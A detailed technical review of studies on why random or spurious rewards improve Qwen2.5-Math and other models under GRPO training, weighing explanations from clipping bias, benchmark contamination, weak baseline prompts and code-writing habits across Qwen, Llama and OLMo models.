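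The gain from forcing the model to open with a sentence about Python is only weak evidence that code helps, because the meaningless LaTeX placeholder text helped the same model more. The forced opening may have helped partly because it mentioned Python and partly because it moved the model away from a default prompt that suits it badly. Forcing an opening of the same length that commits the model to working in prose could separate the two effects.

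In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any response containing the string "python" and 0 to all others. Within 20 steps, the larger model was writing code in over 99% of its answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved by at least as much as they had with the forced opening. This kind of reward soon loses most of its signal, because at a code rate of 99%, about 85% of groups contain code in all 16 responses, which then get the same reward and have no effect on training. The improvement therefore needed only a short period of training on a reward unrelated to correctness.

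However, the format reward, which also ignores correctness, raised accuracy too. A gain under the Python reward is therefore weaker evidence that writing code caused the improvement than it would be in a model that improved only with informative rewards.

The experiments that forbid code test the idea from the other side. Shao and colleagues added a condition to three of the original rewards, so that a response earned 1 only if it met the original rule and did not contain "python". If code were the main source of the improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains should have disappeared. The outcome depended on the reward:

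- With the format reward, the gains did disappear.
- With the incorrect-label reward, the model did as well on MATH-500 as it had when code was allowed. On the harder AMC and AIME competition problems, it still gained, but by less.
- With the ground-truth reward, the model still improved.

The format result is what one would expect if code drove the improvement. The incorrect-label result is harder to reconcile with this, because rewarding incorrect labels improved the model about as much on MATH-500 without code as with it. Shao and colleagues conclude that training can bring out useful habits besides writing code.

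They didn't report the same test for random reward, the case that most needs explaining, and it is hard to see how they could have run it cleanly. A random reward given only to responses without code is no longer random, because it consistently penalizes responses with code.

Less repetition is one of the other habits. Shao and colleagues gave a reward of 0 to any response that contained the same string more than ten times and 1 to all others. Training with this reward improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC, even though it didn't check for code or correctness. They don't report whether the code rate rose in those runs. If it did, the effects of code and of less repetition would be hard to separate here too, since responses with code tend to repeat less.

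### How low was the starting point?

The size of every gain depends on the 49.4% from which the model started, and that figure came from Qwen's default prompt. Shao and colleagues also measured the base model under other prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The words "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
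| Detailed instructions on the form of the answer | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| LaTeX placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The default prompt and SimpleRL-Zoo's contain the same instruction, to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The default has it in the system message, while SimpleRL-Zoo's has it after the question. Moving the instruction from the system message to after the question, and replacing it with a generic line about a helpful assistant, raised accuracy by 13.8 points, the same gain as 300 steps of training with the format reward.

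How often the answers were readable explains only some of these differences. The prompt "Math Problem:" improved accuracy but made readable answers less common, and the prompt with the most readable answers was not the most accurate. Shao and colleagues also doubt that following the format accounts for much of the difference.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely read reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with Qwen's official figures and with standardised evaluations. They found that the starting scores were much too low in most of the papers, and that in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the base model does when properly tested. They argue that better prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing could have produced the same improvement without any training.

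For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, much of this objection holds. The model trained on random rewards finished at 70.8%, which is 7.6 points above the base model with SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt and only 2 points above the base model with placeholder text. The model trained on ground-truth rewards finished 15.3 and 9.7 points above the same two scores. When Shao and colleagues repeated some of the training under each prompt, the runs with the default prompt, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt ended at similar accuracies, so the prompt changed the size of the gain mainly by changing the model's starting accuracy.

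The objection is less damaging to the finding about code. The code rate rose from 65% to 95.6% under random reward whatever the right baseline for accuracy, and a better starting prompt would not undo that increase. The objection does weaken the idea that more code must mean better mathematics. In the summary published with the conference version, Shao and colleagues say that making a model use a favoured style more often can raise its benchmark scores without teaching it new reasoning skills. They recommend that researchers include spurious rewards as a control, so that a method gets credit only for gains beyond those from random rewards.

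All of these measurements come from two base models released in 2024. More recent work still uses models from around that generation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) reports random-reward results for OLMo 2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It is still an open question whether random rewards would lead a newer base model, such as Qwen3.5-9B-Base, to write more code or to shift towards some other habit from its training data.

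## What could make a random reward improve a model?

Shao and colleagues attribute the effects of random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B to GRPO's clipping rule, which they think makes a model's common behaviors more common. Other researchers think the model had already seen the test problems, or that an unsuitable prompt had lowered its starting score. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and most concern the model's accuracy rather than its use of code.

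### Why random rewards should cancel out

In the earlier example of code and prose responses, random rewards cancelled out on average. The general reason is that a group's advantages sum to zero and coin flips give all $G$ rollouts the same expected advantage:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad G\,\mathbb{E}[A_i] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[A_i] = 0$$

Training moves the model's parameters along the gradient of the objective, written $\nabla$. Without clipping, one token contributes the gradient $A_i\nabla\rho_{i,t}$, where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio defined earlier. The coin flips are independent of the response, so the expected gradient is a product of two averages, one of which is zero:

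$$\mathbb{E}[A_i \nabla\rho_{i,t}] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\rho_{i,t}] = 0$$

Each update still changes the model, because the advantages in each group are positive for some rollouts and negative for others. But the changes have no consistent direction, so the model drifts randomly.

Clipping upsets this balance because it removes the gradient in two situations. If a token has a positive advantage and its ratio is already above $1+\varepsilon$, raising it further gains nothing. If it has a negative advantage and its ratio is already below $1-\varepsilon$, lowering it further gains nothing. Above the upper limit, therefore, only the downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit only the upward ones. Write $\mu$ for the average size of the upward push, $P(A_i>0)\,\mathbb{E}[A_i \mid A_i>0]$, which equals the average size of the downward push. The expected gradient for a token,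 as Shao and colleagues derive it, is then

$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla\rho_{i,t} & \text{if } \rho_{i,t} < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho_{i,t} \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho_{i,t} & \text{if } \rho_{i,t} > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

With clipping, random rewards on average push a token's probability back when it moves outside the permitted range. This can't happen on the first update of a batch, because the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one starts at 1. Shao and colleagues made eight updates per batch, so clipping could affect only the last seven.

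A push back towards the old probability doesn't favour any habit by itself. The bias arises because no probability can exceed 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limits for a common token and a rare one are:

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.08, which is out of reach |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

The common token can never cross its upper limit, so clipping never pushes it down, and pushes it up if it falls below 0.72. Every token with an old probability above about 0.83 (1 divided by 1.2) is protected in the same way. Clipping pushes the rare token down as soon as it passes 0.012. Shao and colleagues infer that rare options have difficulty becoming more likely while common ones stay likely, so the model concentrates on what it already tended to do. A model that usually writes a program at some point in its answer would then do so more often.

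The derivation shows the direction of the bias but not its size. Clipping also pushes the rare token's probability up when it falls below 0.008, so it limits movement in both directions, and the common token's probability will seldom drop as far as 0.72 within eight small updates. Experiments are needed to show whether the remaining bias has a meaningful effect over hundreds of steps.

### Training with clipping removed

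Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. In one set of runs, they deleted it from the objective and kept the eight updates per batch. In the other two sets, they made only one update per batch, either by using all the rollouts at once or by collecting fewer rollouts. With a single update, the ratio stays at 1, so clipping never applies.

Their longest comparison covers 650 steps. Only the model trained with ordinary clipping wrote more code, and its MATH-500 score rose by about 21 points. The average probability of sampled tokens also rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it, as the theory predicts.

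Repeating the runs with different random seeds gave less clear results. Accuracy rose consistently in runs with clipping and stayed within a narrow range in runs with one update per batch. Runs with clipping removed varied enormously. They showed no meaningful gain on average, but some reached high accuracy, so a large gain does not require clipping. Shao and colleagues suspect that groups of 16 rollouts make the updates noisy, and that without clipping to limit the updates, the noise sometimes reinforces a useful pattern by chance.

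The runs with one update per batch are weaker evidence than they look, because they made an eighth as many updates per step as ordinary runs. Measured in updates, 650 of their steps equal about 81 ordinary steps, and the 200 steps covered by the repeats with different seeds equal 25. The plots of these repeats show accuracy but not the code rate, so it's unclear whether the runs without clipping that happened to improve were the ones that wrote more code.

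### Is the effect of clipping large enough?

Chen and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems, with the same clipping limit, group size and learning rate, but in a different software framework. They got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy on MATH-500 sometimes declined with clipping and often rose without it. In their runs, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and at most 0.2%, whereas the share in GRPO training generally is usually below 1%.

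They also prove that, for a simplified version of the update, the average magnitude of the ordinary part of the objective is at least 17 times that of the correction from upper clipping. They conclude that the correction is too small for the model to learn anything from it.

This comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because under random rewards the larger part has no consistent direction. Suppose each update moves the model 17 units in a random direction and 1 unit in a fixed one. After $n$ updates, the random part has typically moved it about $17\sqrt{n}$ units and the fixed part $n$ units, so the two are equal after 289 updates. Shao and colleagues' 300 steps contain 2,400 updates. The true ratio may be far above 17, and the correction may not always point the same way, so the bound doesn't show that clipping explains the improvement either. The runs that improved without clipping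 are better evidence against that explanation.

The two teams' results differ less than their conclusions do. Both saw some runs without clipping improve and found such runs erratic, so they disagree about the average of a small number of very noisy runs. They also used different prompts, which matters a great deal for this model. Chen and colleagues cite a third team, Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards don't consistently help and can make a model worse. That team attributes the reported gains partly to how researchers evaluated the models.

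### Entropy and the strength of the model

Chen and colleagues think that clipping does something other than teach. It lowers the model's *entropy*, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over different responses $y$ to a problem $x$:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

A model with low entropy gives nearly the same response every time. Under random rewards, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Chen and colleagues calculate that, for a choice between two options, random rewards without clipping tend to lower entropy when the likelier option has a probability below about 0.82 and to raise it when the probability is higher.

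This agrees with Shao and colleagues' finding that token probabilities rise when clipping is on. The teams disagree about whether this concentration of probability causes the accuracy gains. Chen and colleagues say it can help but doesn't have to. If a model solves a problem in 6 of 10 attempts, training it to always give its most common answer will make it always right. On a harder problem, where 3 attempts in 10 are right and 5 agree on the same wrong answer, the same training will make it always wrong. Lower entropy should therefore help a model on problems it can mostly solve and hurt it on the rest.

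Their experiments fit this. When they replaced the training problems with harder ones from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data without improving much. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved steadily at first. In a run on the easier problems without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy collapsed. With clipping, it did not collapse, and it made gains comparable to those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

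Neither of the stronger models is a base model. QwQ-32B is a finished reasoning model from the Qwen team, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on solutions written by its reasoning model R1. Their results show that random rewards can help outside the Qwen2.5-Math family, but they don't show that a Llama base model has habits worth amplifying.

To explain why stronger models would benefit, Chen and colleagues count how much credit random rewards misdirect. If $n_c$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the expected loss of credit to the correct ones is

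$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. The variance shrinks in the same proportion, which would explain why strong models have smoother training curves. But the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 rollouts are correct, so it doesn't by itself distinguish strong models from weak ones. Chen and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of error and show that rewarding wrong answers accounts for a smaller share of the loss in strong models.

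A more serious problem is that $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ is also exactly the credit that correct rollouts would receive from an accurate reward, so random rewards leave them with zero credit on average, however strong the model is. The argument can explain why random rewards disturb a strong model less, but not why they would push it towards right answers. Current accuracy also can't be the full explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports that two checkpoints of one model responded differently to identical rollouts and rewards.

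### Had the model seen the test problems?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for the cause in the model's training data. They gave the model only the opening of test problems and checked whether it could reproduce the rest word for word. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and no chat template. Given the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks whether $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and went on to the correct answer of 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different problem, about divisors.

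With the first 60% of each problem as the prompt, the models reproduced the remainder exactly in these shares of cases:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The version of LiveMathBench in this test dates from May 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had almost certainly trained on many of the MATH-500 problems, because a model can't plausibly guess the second part of a competition problem word for word more than half the time. Even when given only the first 40% of each problem, it completed 39.2% of the MATH-500 problems.

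When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, its continuation contained the correct answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Shao and colleagues measured only 49.4% for Qwen with the complete problems and its default prompt. Wu and colleagues' scoring was more lenient, since it only checked whether the correct answer appeared, but Qwen evidently had knowledge that the default prompt didn't bring out.

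Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards led the model to retrieve answers it had memorised. They accept that clipping drives this change, but they think it amplifies memorised answers rather than a style of reasoning.

The benchmark results partly support the memorisation explanation. Under random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 10 points on AIME 2024, where it could complete a fifth of the problems, and little on AIME 2025, where it could complete none. But memorised answers can't explain everything the base model does with these problems. When Shao and colleagues changed the number in the base-six problem described earlier, the model still answered correctly, although a memorised answer would have been wrong.

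### Random rewards on new problems

If random rewards work by releasing memorised answers, they should fail on problems that no model has seen. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into random arithmetic expressions. One example with five operations is

$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.00037$$

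They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and tested it on another 300, once with expressions of five operations and once with ten. A model almost never gets every decimal right, so the accurate reward gave partial credit for being close:

$$r = 1 - \tfrac12\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big) - \tfrac12\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+10^{-6}},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer and $b$ is the correct one. An answer of 8586 to the example gets almost the full reward, and 8587 gets about half.

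With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. In two trials with random rewards, training was unstable and produced no reliable gain. Rewarding common wrong answers did no better, and inverting the reward made the model collapse. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that Qwen's strength in mathematics is not enough to make random rewards work.

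However, their new problems also test a different skill from MATH-500. An expression with ten operations requires accurate calculation but hardly any choice of method. An interpreter would solve it at once, but a model that writes a program without running it still has to work out the digits itself. So even if random rewards did make the model write more code, there is little reason to expect higher scores on this task. The failure fits the code explanation about as well as the contamination explanation. Two trials are also few for training whose results vary so much from run to run.

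*Probe with Participation Trophies* reports the opposite result for OLMo 2. In some runs with random rewards, some checkpoints improved a great deal on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Leaked answers can't explain these gains, since these problems were also new.

In one of its experiments, the researchers replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The checkpoint scored 20.5% on real test problems before training with random rewards, and the best of 32 runs reached 68.5% afterward. When the researchers replaced the instruction with random tokens as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The best of 32 runs doesn't show the typical result, but the model can't have improved by recalling answers to its training problems, because there were none. The researchers acknowledge that it may simply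 have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

### Tracing memorised answers inside the network

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B for retrieval of memorised answers, comparing the model with a version Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards.

They began with *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For an answer $Y$ of $T$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ to a prompt $X$, it is

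$$\mathrm{PPL}(Y\mid X) = \exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid X,\,y_{<t})\right)$$

Over 150 steps of training, the model got better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems (its perplexity on them fell) but worse at predicting the full text. Yan and colleagues see this divergence as a sign of a shortcut from a familiar problem to its stored answer. In Llama and OLMo, perplexity rose on both the answers and the full text. These measurements come from a run that rewarded incorrect labels, so they may not hold for random rewards.

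To find the shortcut, Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the improvement this recovered. Copying activations from the MLP blocks, which researchers often regard as a store of facts, recovered most of it, while copying them from the attention blocks recovered less. The recovery stayed high up to layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of an answer and that the later layers adapt to it. They also report that strengthening or weakening particular neurons in the MLP blocks could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated benchmarks without harming its general reasoning.

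This is good evidence that spurious rewards changed something specific and fairly localised. The evidence that the model was recalling memorised answers is weaker, because Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the base model got it wrong and the trained model got it right. That group would also include any question the model newly solved by writing code, avoiding repetition or finishing its answer properly. The comparison with Llama doesn't separate these possibilities, because Llama gained little from spurious rewards and there was little improvement to trace.

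Yan and colleagues study contamination in MATH-500 and MinervaMath because performance on these two benchmarks changed most under spurious rewards. But in Wu and colleagues' audit, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of the 272 MinervaMath problems when given the first 60% of each. If MinervaMath is as uncontaminated as this suggests, a large gain on it is further evidence against contamination as the cause.

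On LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues use as a clean control, spurious rewards brought a small gain. The same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had, so they too accept that recall doesn't explain all of the improvement.

### How much of the gain is a recovery from a bad prompt?

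The third candidate explanation is the model's starting score. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with and without Qwen's official chat template, using greedy decoding. It scored 72.2% when given only the question. With the template, it scored 21.6 points lower, close to Shao and colleagues' starting score of 49.4%. The score of general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B fell even more, but those of the instruction-tuned Qwen models, which had been trained on the template, fell very little. The drop for Qwen2.5-Math-7B agrees with Liu and colleagues' earlier comparison of prompt formats.

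The 70.8% that the model reached under random rewards is no improvement on 72.2%. Wu and colleagues likewise say that training in their own runs mostly brought the model back to the score it already had without the template. Both comparisons support Chandak and colleagues' objection about low starting scores.

Shao and colleagues showed in Spurious Rewards that even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text can raise the score. Not every irrelevant text does, and they warn that a prompt may help because the model is oversensitive to its context, not because of anything the prompt contains. They conjecture that most behaviours a prompt can bring out are also ones that reinforcement learning brings out easily.

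A poor starting point can explain why the gain was so large, but not why training on noise moved the model in the right direction. It does make the improvement less surprising, because the model could already solve these problems and training only had to weaken the template's effect. Many different parameter changes might do that. With a good prompt, there is less lost performance to recover, and a random change is more likely to do harm.

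### Which explanations are compatible, and which involve code?

Clipping, contamination and a bad prompt could all contribute to the improvement from a random reward. Clipping could amplify what the model already does, including recalling memorised solutions, and a bad prompt could leave more room for improvement. Memorised solutions may also contain code. When Qwen2.5 models answered truncated problems correctly, Wu and colleagues found coherent reasoning in the responses and sometimes valid Python that had not been executed. A reader could not tell from such a response alone whether the model had recalled the solution or reasoned in code.

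Two disagreements are harder to reconcile. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, but Chen and colleagues saw better results without it. Wu and colleagues found no reliable gain from random rewards on new problems, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports large ones. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the studies behind the main explanations used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

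Only the clipping explanation directly predicts that a model will write more code, and only if the model already writes code often. Chen and colleagues' account implies much the same, since a model that concentrates on its more likely responses will probably settle on its more common style. Contamination would raise the code rate only if the memorised solutions contain programs. The prompt explanation makes no prediction about code.

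Even if recall and a better fit to the template produced the whole accuracy gain on MATH-500, the rise in the code rate would still need explaining, so the gain and the rise may have different causes. The best evidence about the rise is Shao and colleagues' comparison with and without clipping, which needs repeating with the code rate recorded for every seed. Their code rates come from MATH-500, so counting programs on LiveMathBench before and after training would show whether the model also writes more code on problems it cannot recall.

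Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B completes truncated benchmark problems much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B does, so contamination remains a concern in the newer Qwen generation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* also reports that, in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, large gains from random rewards appear only at checkpoints from late in mid-training. Those results concern accuracy, so they don't show whether clipping makes any newer base model write more code.

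## Do Llama, OLMo and general-purpose Qwen models develop the same strategies?

If clipping amplifies whatever a model already does most often, random rewards should lead to more code only in models that already write a lot of it. Shao and colleagues repeated their training, with the same five rewards, on eight models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family:

- the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters
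- OLMo2-7B, a base model, and OLMo2-7B-SFT, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on instructions
- Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, each as a base model and in Meta's instruction-tuned version

Models from the same family mostly responded alike, and Shao and colleagues suspect this is because their pretraining data is similar. Both Qwen models improved clearly under every reward except the random one, even when the rewarded labels were wrong. The two OLMo models stayed roughly level under spurious rewards and improved significantly only with ground-truth rewards. The Llama models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse.

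The same divide appeared with two published methods that need few or no correct labels. One uses the model's own most common answer as the label, and the other trains on a single problem. Both consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve the others.

### Which models write code, and does it help them?

Before any reinforcement learning, most of these models wrote code in either nearly every answer or none. The table also shows what happened when Shao and colleagues forced each response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", an opening that had raised the accuracy of both Qwen2.5-Math models.

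| Model | Code rate | MATH-500 accuracy | Accuracy with forced opening | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 41.6% | 22.2% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 15.2% | −21.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 8.2% | −28.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | 9.0% | 7.8% | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 3.0% | 13.0% | +10.0 |

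Shao and colleagues say that the Llama models in general write no code, but they list zero rates only for the two instruction-tuned versions. The zeros for OLMo2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B don't show that these models prefer prose. Both are base models that received the question with no system prompt, and they scored only 9.0% and 3.0%, so they may often have failed to produce a usable answer in any style. Zero in 500 responses is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, which would still produce code about six times in the 1,024 rollouts of each training step.

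Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT write code in almost all their answers, but those answers are correct less often than the ones in prose. Qwen2.5-7B was right in 39.9% of its answers with code and 61.5% of those in prose. For OLMo2-7B-SFT, the figures were 21.0% and 40.0%. The prose figures come from very few answers, about 39 for Qwen2.5-7B and only 10 for OLMo2-7B-SFT. Each model also chose which problems to solve in prose, so those problems may have been easier.

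The forced opening changed more than how often the models wrote code, so its results don't show whether code itself is harmful. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers. If it had written code in all of them at the usual 39.9% accuracy, its score would have fallen by less than 2 points, but it fell by 19.4. Announcing Python in the first sentence may have made the model skip the reasoning it would normally write before a program. Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote code by itself but gained 10 points when forced to. Its starting score was only 3.0%, so almost any opening that got it to attempt the problem might have helped.

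OLMo2-7B-SFT often wrote code, while its base model, OLMo2-7B, wrote none under the same conditions. This shows that the habit of writing code can come from fine-tuning.

### Why correct rewards move Qwen2.5-7B away from code

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the code rate rose under most rewards, but in Qwen2.5-7B it fell whenever the reward depended on the answer, even if the rewarded answer was wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found the same pattern with DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. Their Qwen2.5-7B started with a code rate of 89.1% and an accuracy of 40.8% on MATH-500. After 300 steps, it had reached:

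| Reward | Code rate | MATH-500 accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 12.4% | 71.0% | 30.2 |
| Incorrect label | 28.1% | 57.0% | 16.2 |
| Random | 94.2% | 57.5% | 16.7 |
| Format | 96.7% | 55.3% | 14.5 |

GRPO's arithmetic explains the first row. Suppose that the two accuracies Shao and colleagues measured, 39.9% with code and 61.5% in prose, held for rollouts of a single problem. The average reward would be 0.416, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. The average advantage of each style would then be

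$$A_{\text{prose}} \approx \frac{0.615-0.416}{0.49} \approx +0.40, \qquad A_{\text{code}} \approx \frac{0.399-0.416}{0.49} \approx -0.03$$

With prose in 7.8% of rollouts, about 73% of groups of 16 would contain at least one prose answer to compare with the rest, so training would reinforce prose on most problems from the first step and prose would become more common. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answers with code were more accurate at the start, so training initially reinforced code. Training reinforces whichever style works better for a given model, if the model produces both.

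Switching from code to prose explains only part of the improvement. If the code rate had fallen from 89.1% to 12.4% while accuracy with code and accuracy with prose both stayed the same, overall accuracy would have risen by about 17 points, a little over half of the 30 observed. Shao and colleagues report that 93.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from problems on which the model switched from code to prose, but this doesn't show that switching caused the gain. The model initially used code on 92.2% of the problems, so once it had moved almost entirely to prose, nearly any improvement would have fallen on switched problems, whatever the cause.

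The random reward raised accuracy by 16.7 points while the code rate also rose slightly. Because this model does worse with code, the change in style should have lowered accuracy by about a point, so the whole gain must have come from something else. The incorrect labels brought almost the same gain with a code rate of 28.1%. For general-purpose Qwen, then, large gains from spurious rewards don't depend on writing either more or less code. Better-formatted answers are a plausible cause, since rewarding only the format raised accuracy nearly as much.

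The clipping explanation predicts the rise from 89.1% to 94.2%, because code was already the common choice. The rise happened even though DAPO raises the upper clipping limit, here from 1.2 to 1.28, to let rare tokens gain more probability. But the rise was small, and the pattern didn't hold on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles. There the model's code rate fell from 57.3% to 48.2% under random rewards and to 21.7% under correct rewards.

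### Why forbidding Python helps some models

Shao and colleagues combined their original rewards with a condition that responses containing "python" received no reward. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this removed the gain from the format reward. In the two models that use code badly, the combined rewards often worked better than the originals. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse under the original format and incorrect-label rewards, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, when the condition was added.

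The plain format reward gives boxed answers the same advantage with or without code, so it doesn't correct the model's preference for code. Under the combined reward, only prose answers can earn a reward. OLMo2-7B-SFT writes prose in 2% of its responses, so at first only about 28% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a prose answer. When a prose answer with a filled box appears, it is usually the only rewarded rollout in its group, which gives it an advantage of +3.87. A few such updates can make a rare style much more common.

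This reward does not measure whether the answer is right. It helps because the researchers already know which style suits the model and build that knowledge into the ban. A reward that improves one model family by changing its style can therefore fail to help another, or make it worse, so a method's success on Qwen2.5-Math is limited evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

### Llama can gain from noise without writing code

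Shao and colleagues' results might suggest that spurious rewards work only through a Qwen habit. *Mirage or Method?* proposes instead that they work wherever the model is already good at the task. The researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. They sample $n$ answers to each problem, count the correct ones, $c$, and average this estimate over the problems:

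$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, a single attempt succeeds 12.5% of the time, but eight attempts include at least one correct answer about 77% of the time. A high pass@k means the model can solve the problems, even if it rarely does on the first try.

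By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B was strong at mathematics and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was weak. Both were strong on two parts of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning problems designed to depend little on prior knowledge. One part, Operation, asks the model to apply newly defined mathematical operators, and the other, Counterfactual, to reason from premises that contradict real-world facts. After training on mathematics for MATH-500 and on SynLogic puzzles for the other two, Llama's accuracy was as follows:

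| Reward | MATH-500 | Operation | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.5% | 60.4% | 86.4% |
| Correct answer | 38.6% | 76.0% | 88.8% |
| Random | 26.8% | 69.2% | 87.2% |
| Incorrect label | 26.4% | 70.0% | 83.2% |
| Format | 31.5% | 68.8% | 85.6% |

All three noisy rewards raised Llama's score on Operation by 8 to 10 points, though the model wrote no code on that task before or after training with them. Its only code on either KOR-Bench task appeared after training with correct rewards, in 0.8% of Operation answers. The researchers attribute this code to training puzzles that require the answer in a code block. So random rewards can improve a model's score without amplifying an existing habit of writing code.

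The gain is also hard to attribute to leaked test problems. When the researchers gave each model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each question in Operation and Counterfactual, neither model completed any of them word for word. *Reasoning or Memorization?* traced Qwen's gains to memorised benchmarks, but memorisation can't explain an improvement on these questions.

The general claim about strong tasks has less support. *Mirage or Method?* counts Counterfactual among the tasks where noisy rewards work for Llama, but in the table, random rewards changed the score by less than one point and the other two lowered it slightly. Llama began at 86.4% there, so it had little room to improve. Operation is the only one of these tasks with a clear gain. Its scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions, so the 8.8-point gain from random rewards amounts to 22 questions.

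Operation also seems easy to improve with almost any training. When the researchers trained Llama on only one or two logic puzzles, its score on Operation rose by 9 to 13 points, and in one of these runs its accuracy on the training puzzle stayed at zero. The format reward helped about as much as the random one. Llama may simply have learned to present its answers the way the grading program expected. The researchers didn't test this, but it would explain why such different rewards had nearly the same effect.

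In mathematics, noisy rewards hurt Llama more than Qwen, even when most of the rewards are correct. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments by Lv and colleagues in which the reward was reversed for a fixed share of training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions reversed, against 75.85% with none. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. With 30% reversed, a correct answer earns the reward 70% of the time and a wrong one 30%, a difference of 40 percentage points. With 40% reversed, the difference is only 20 points, so Llama collapsed with twice as much useful signal as Qwen had when it scored 72.02%.

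### Teaching different models to search

A search engine returns information the model may not have, so a correct answer can depend directly on the search. Several teams have trained models to search with few or no demonstrations, and their studies include Llama models more often than the interpreter studies do.

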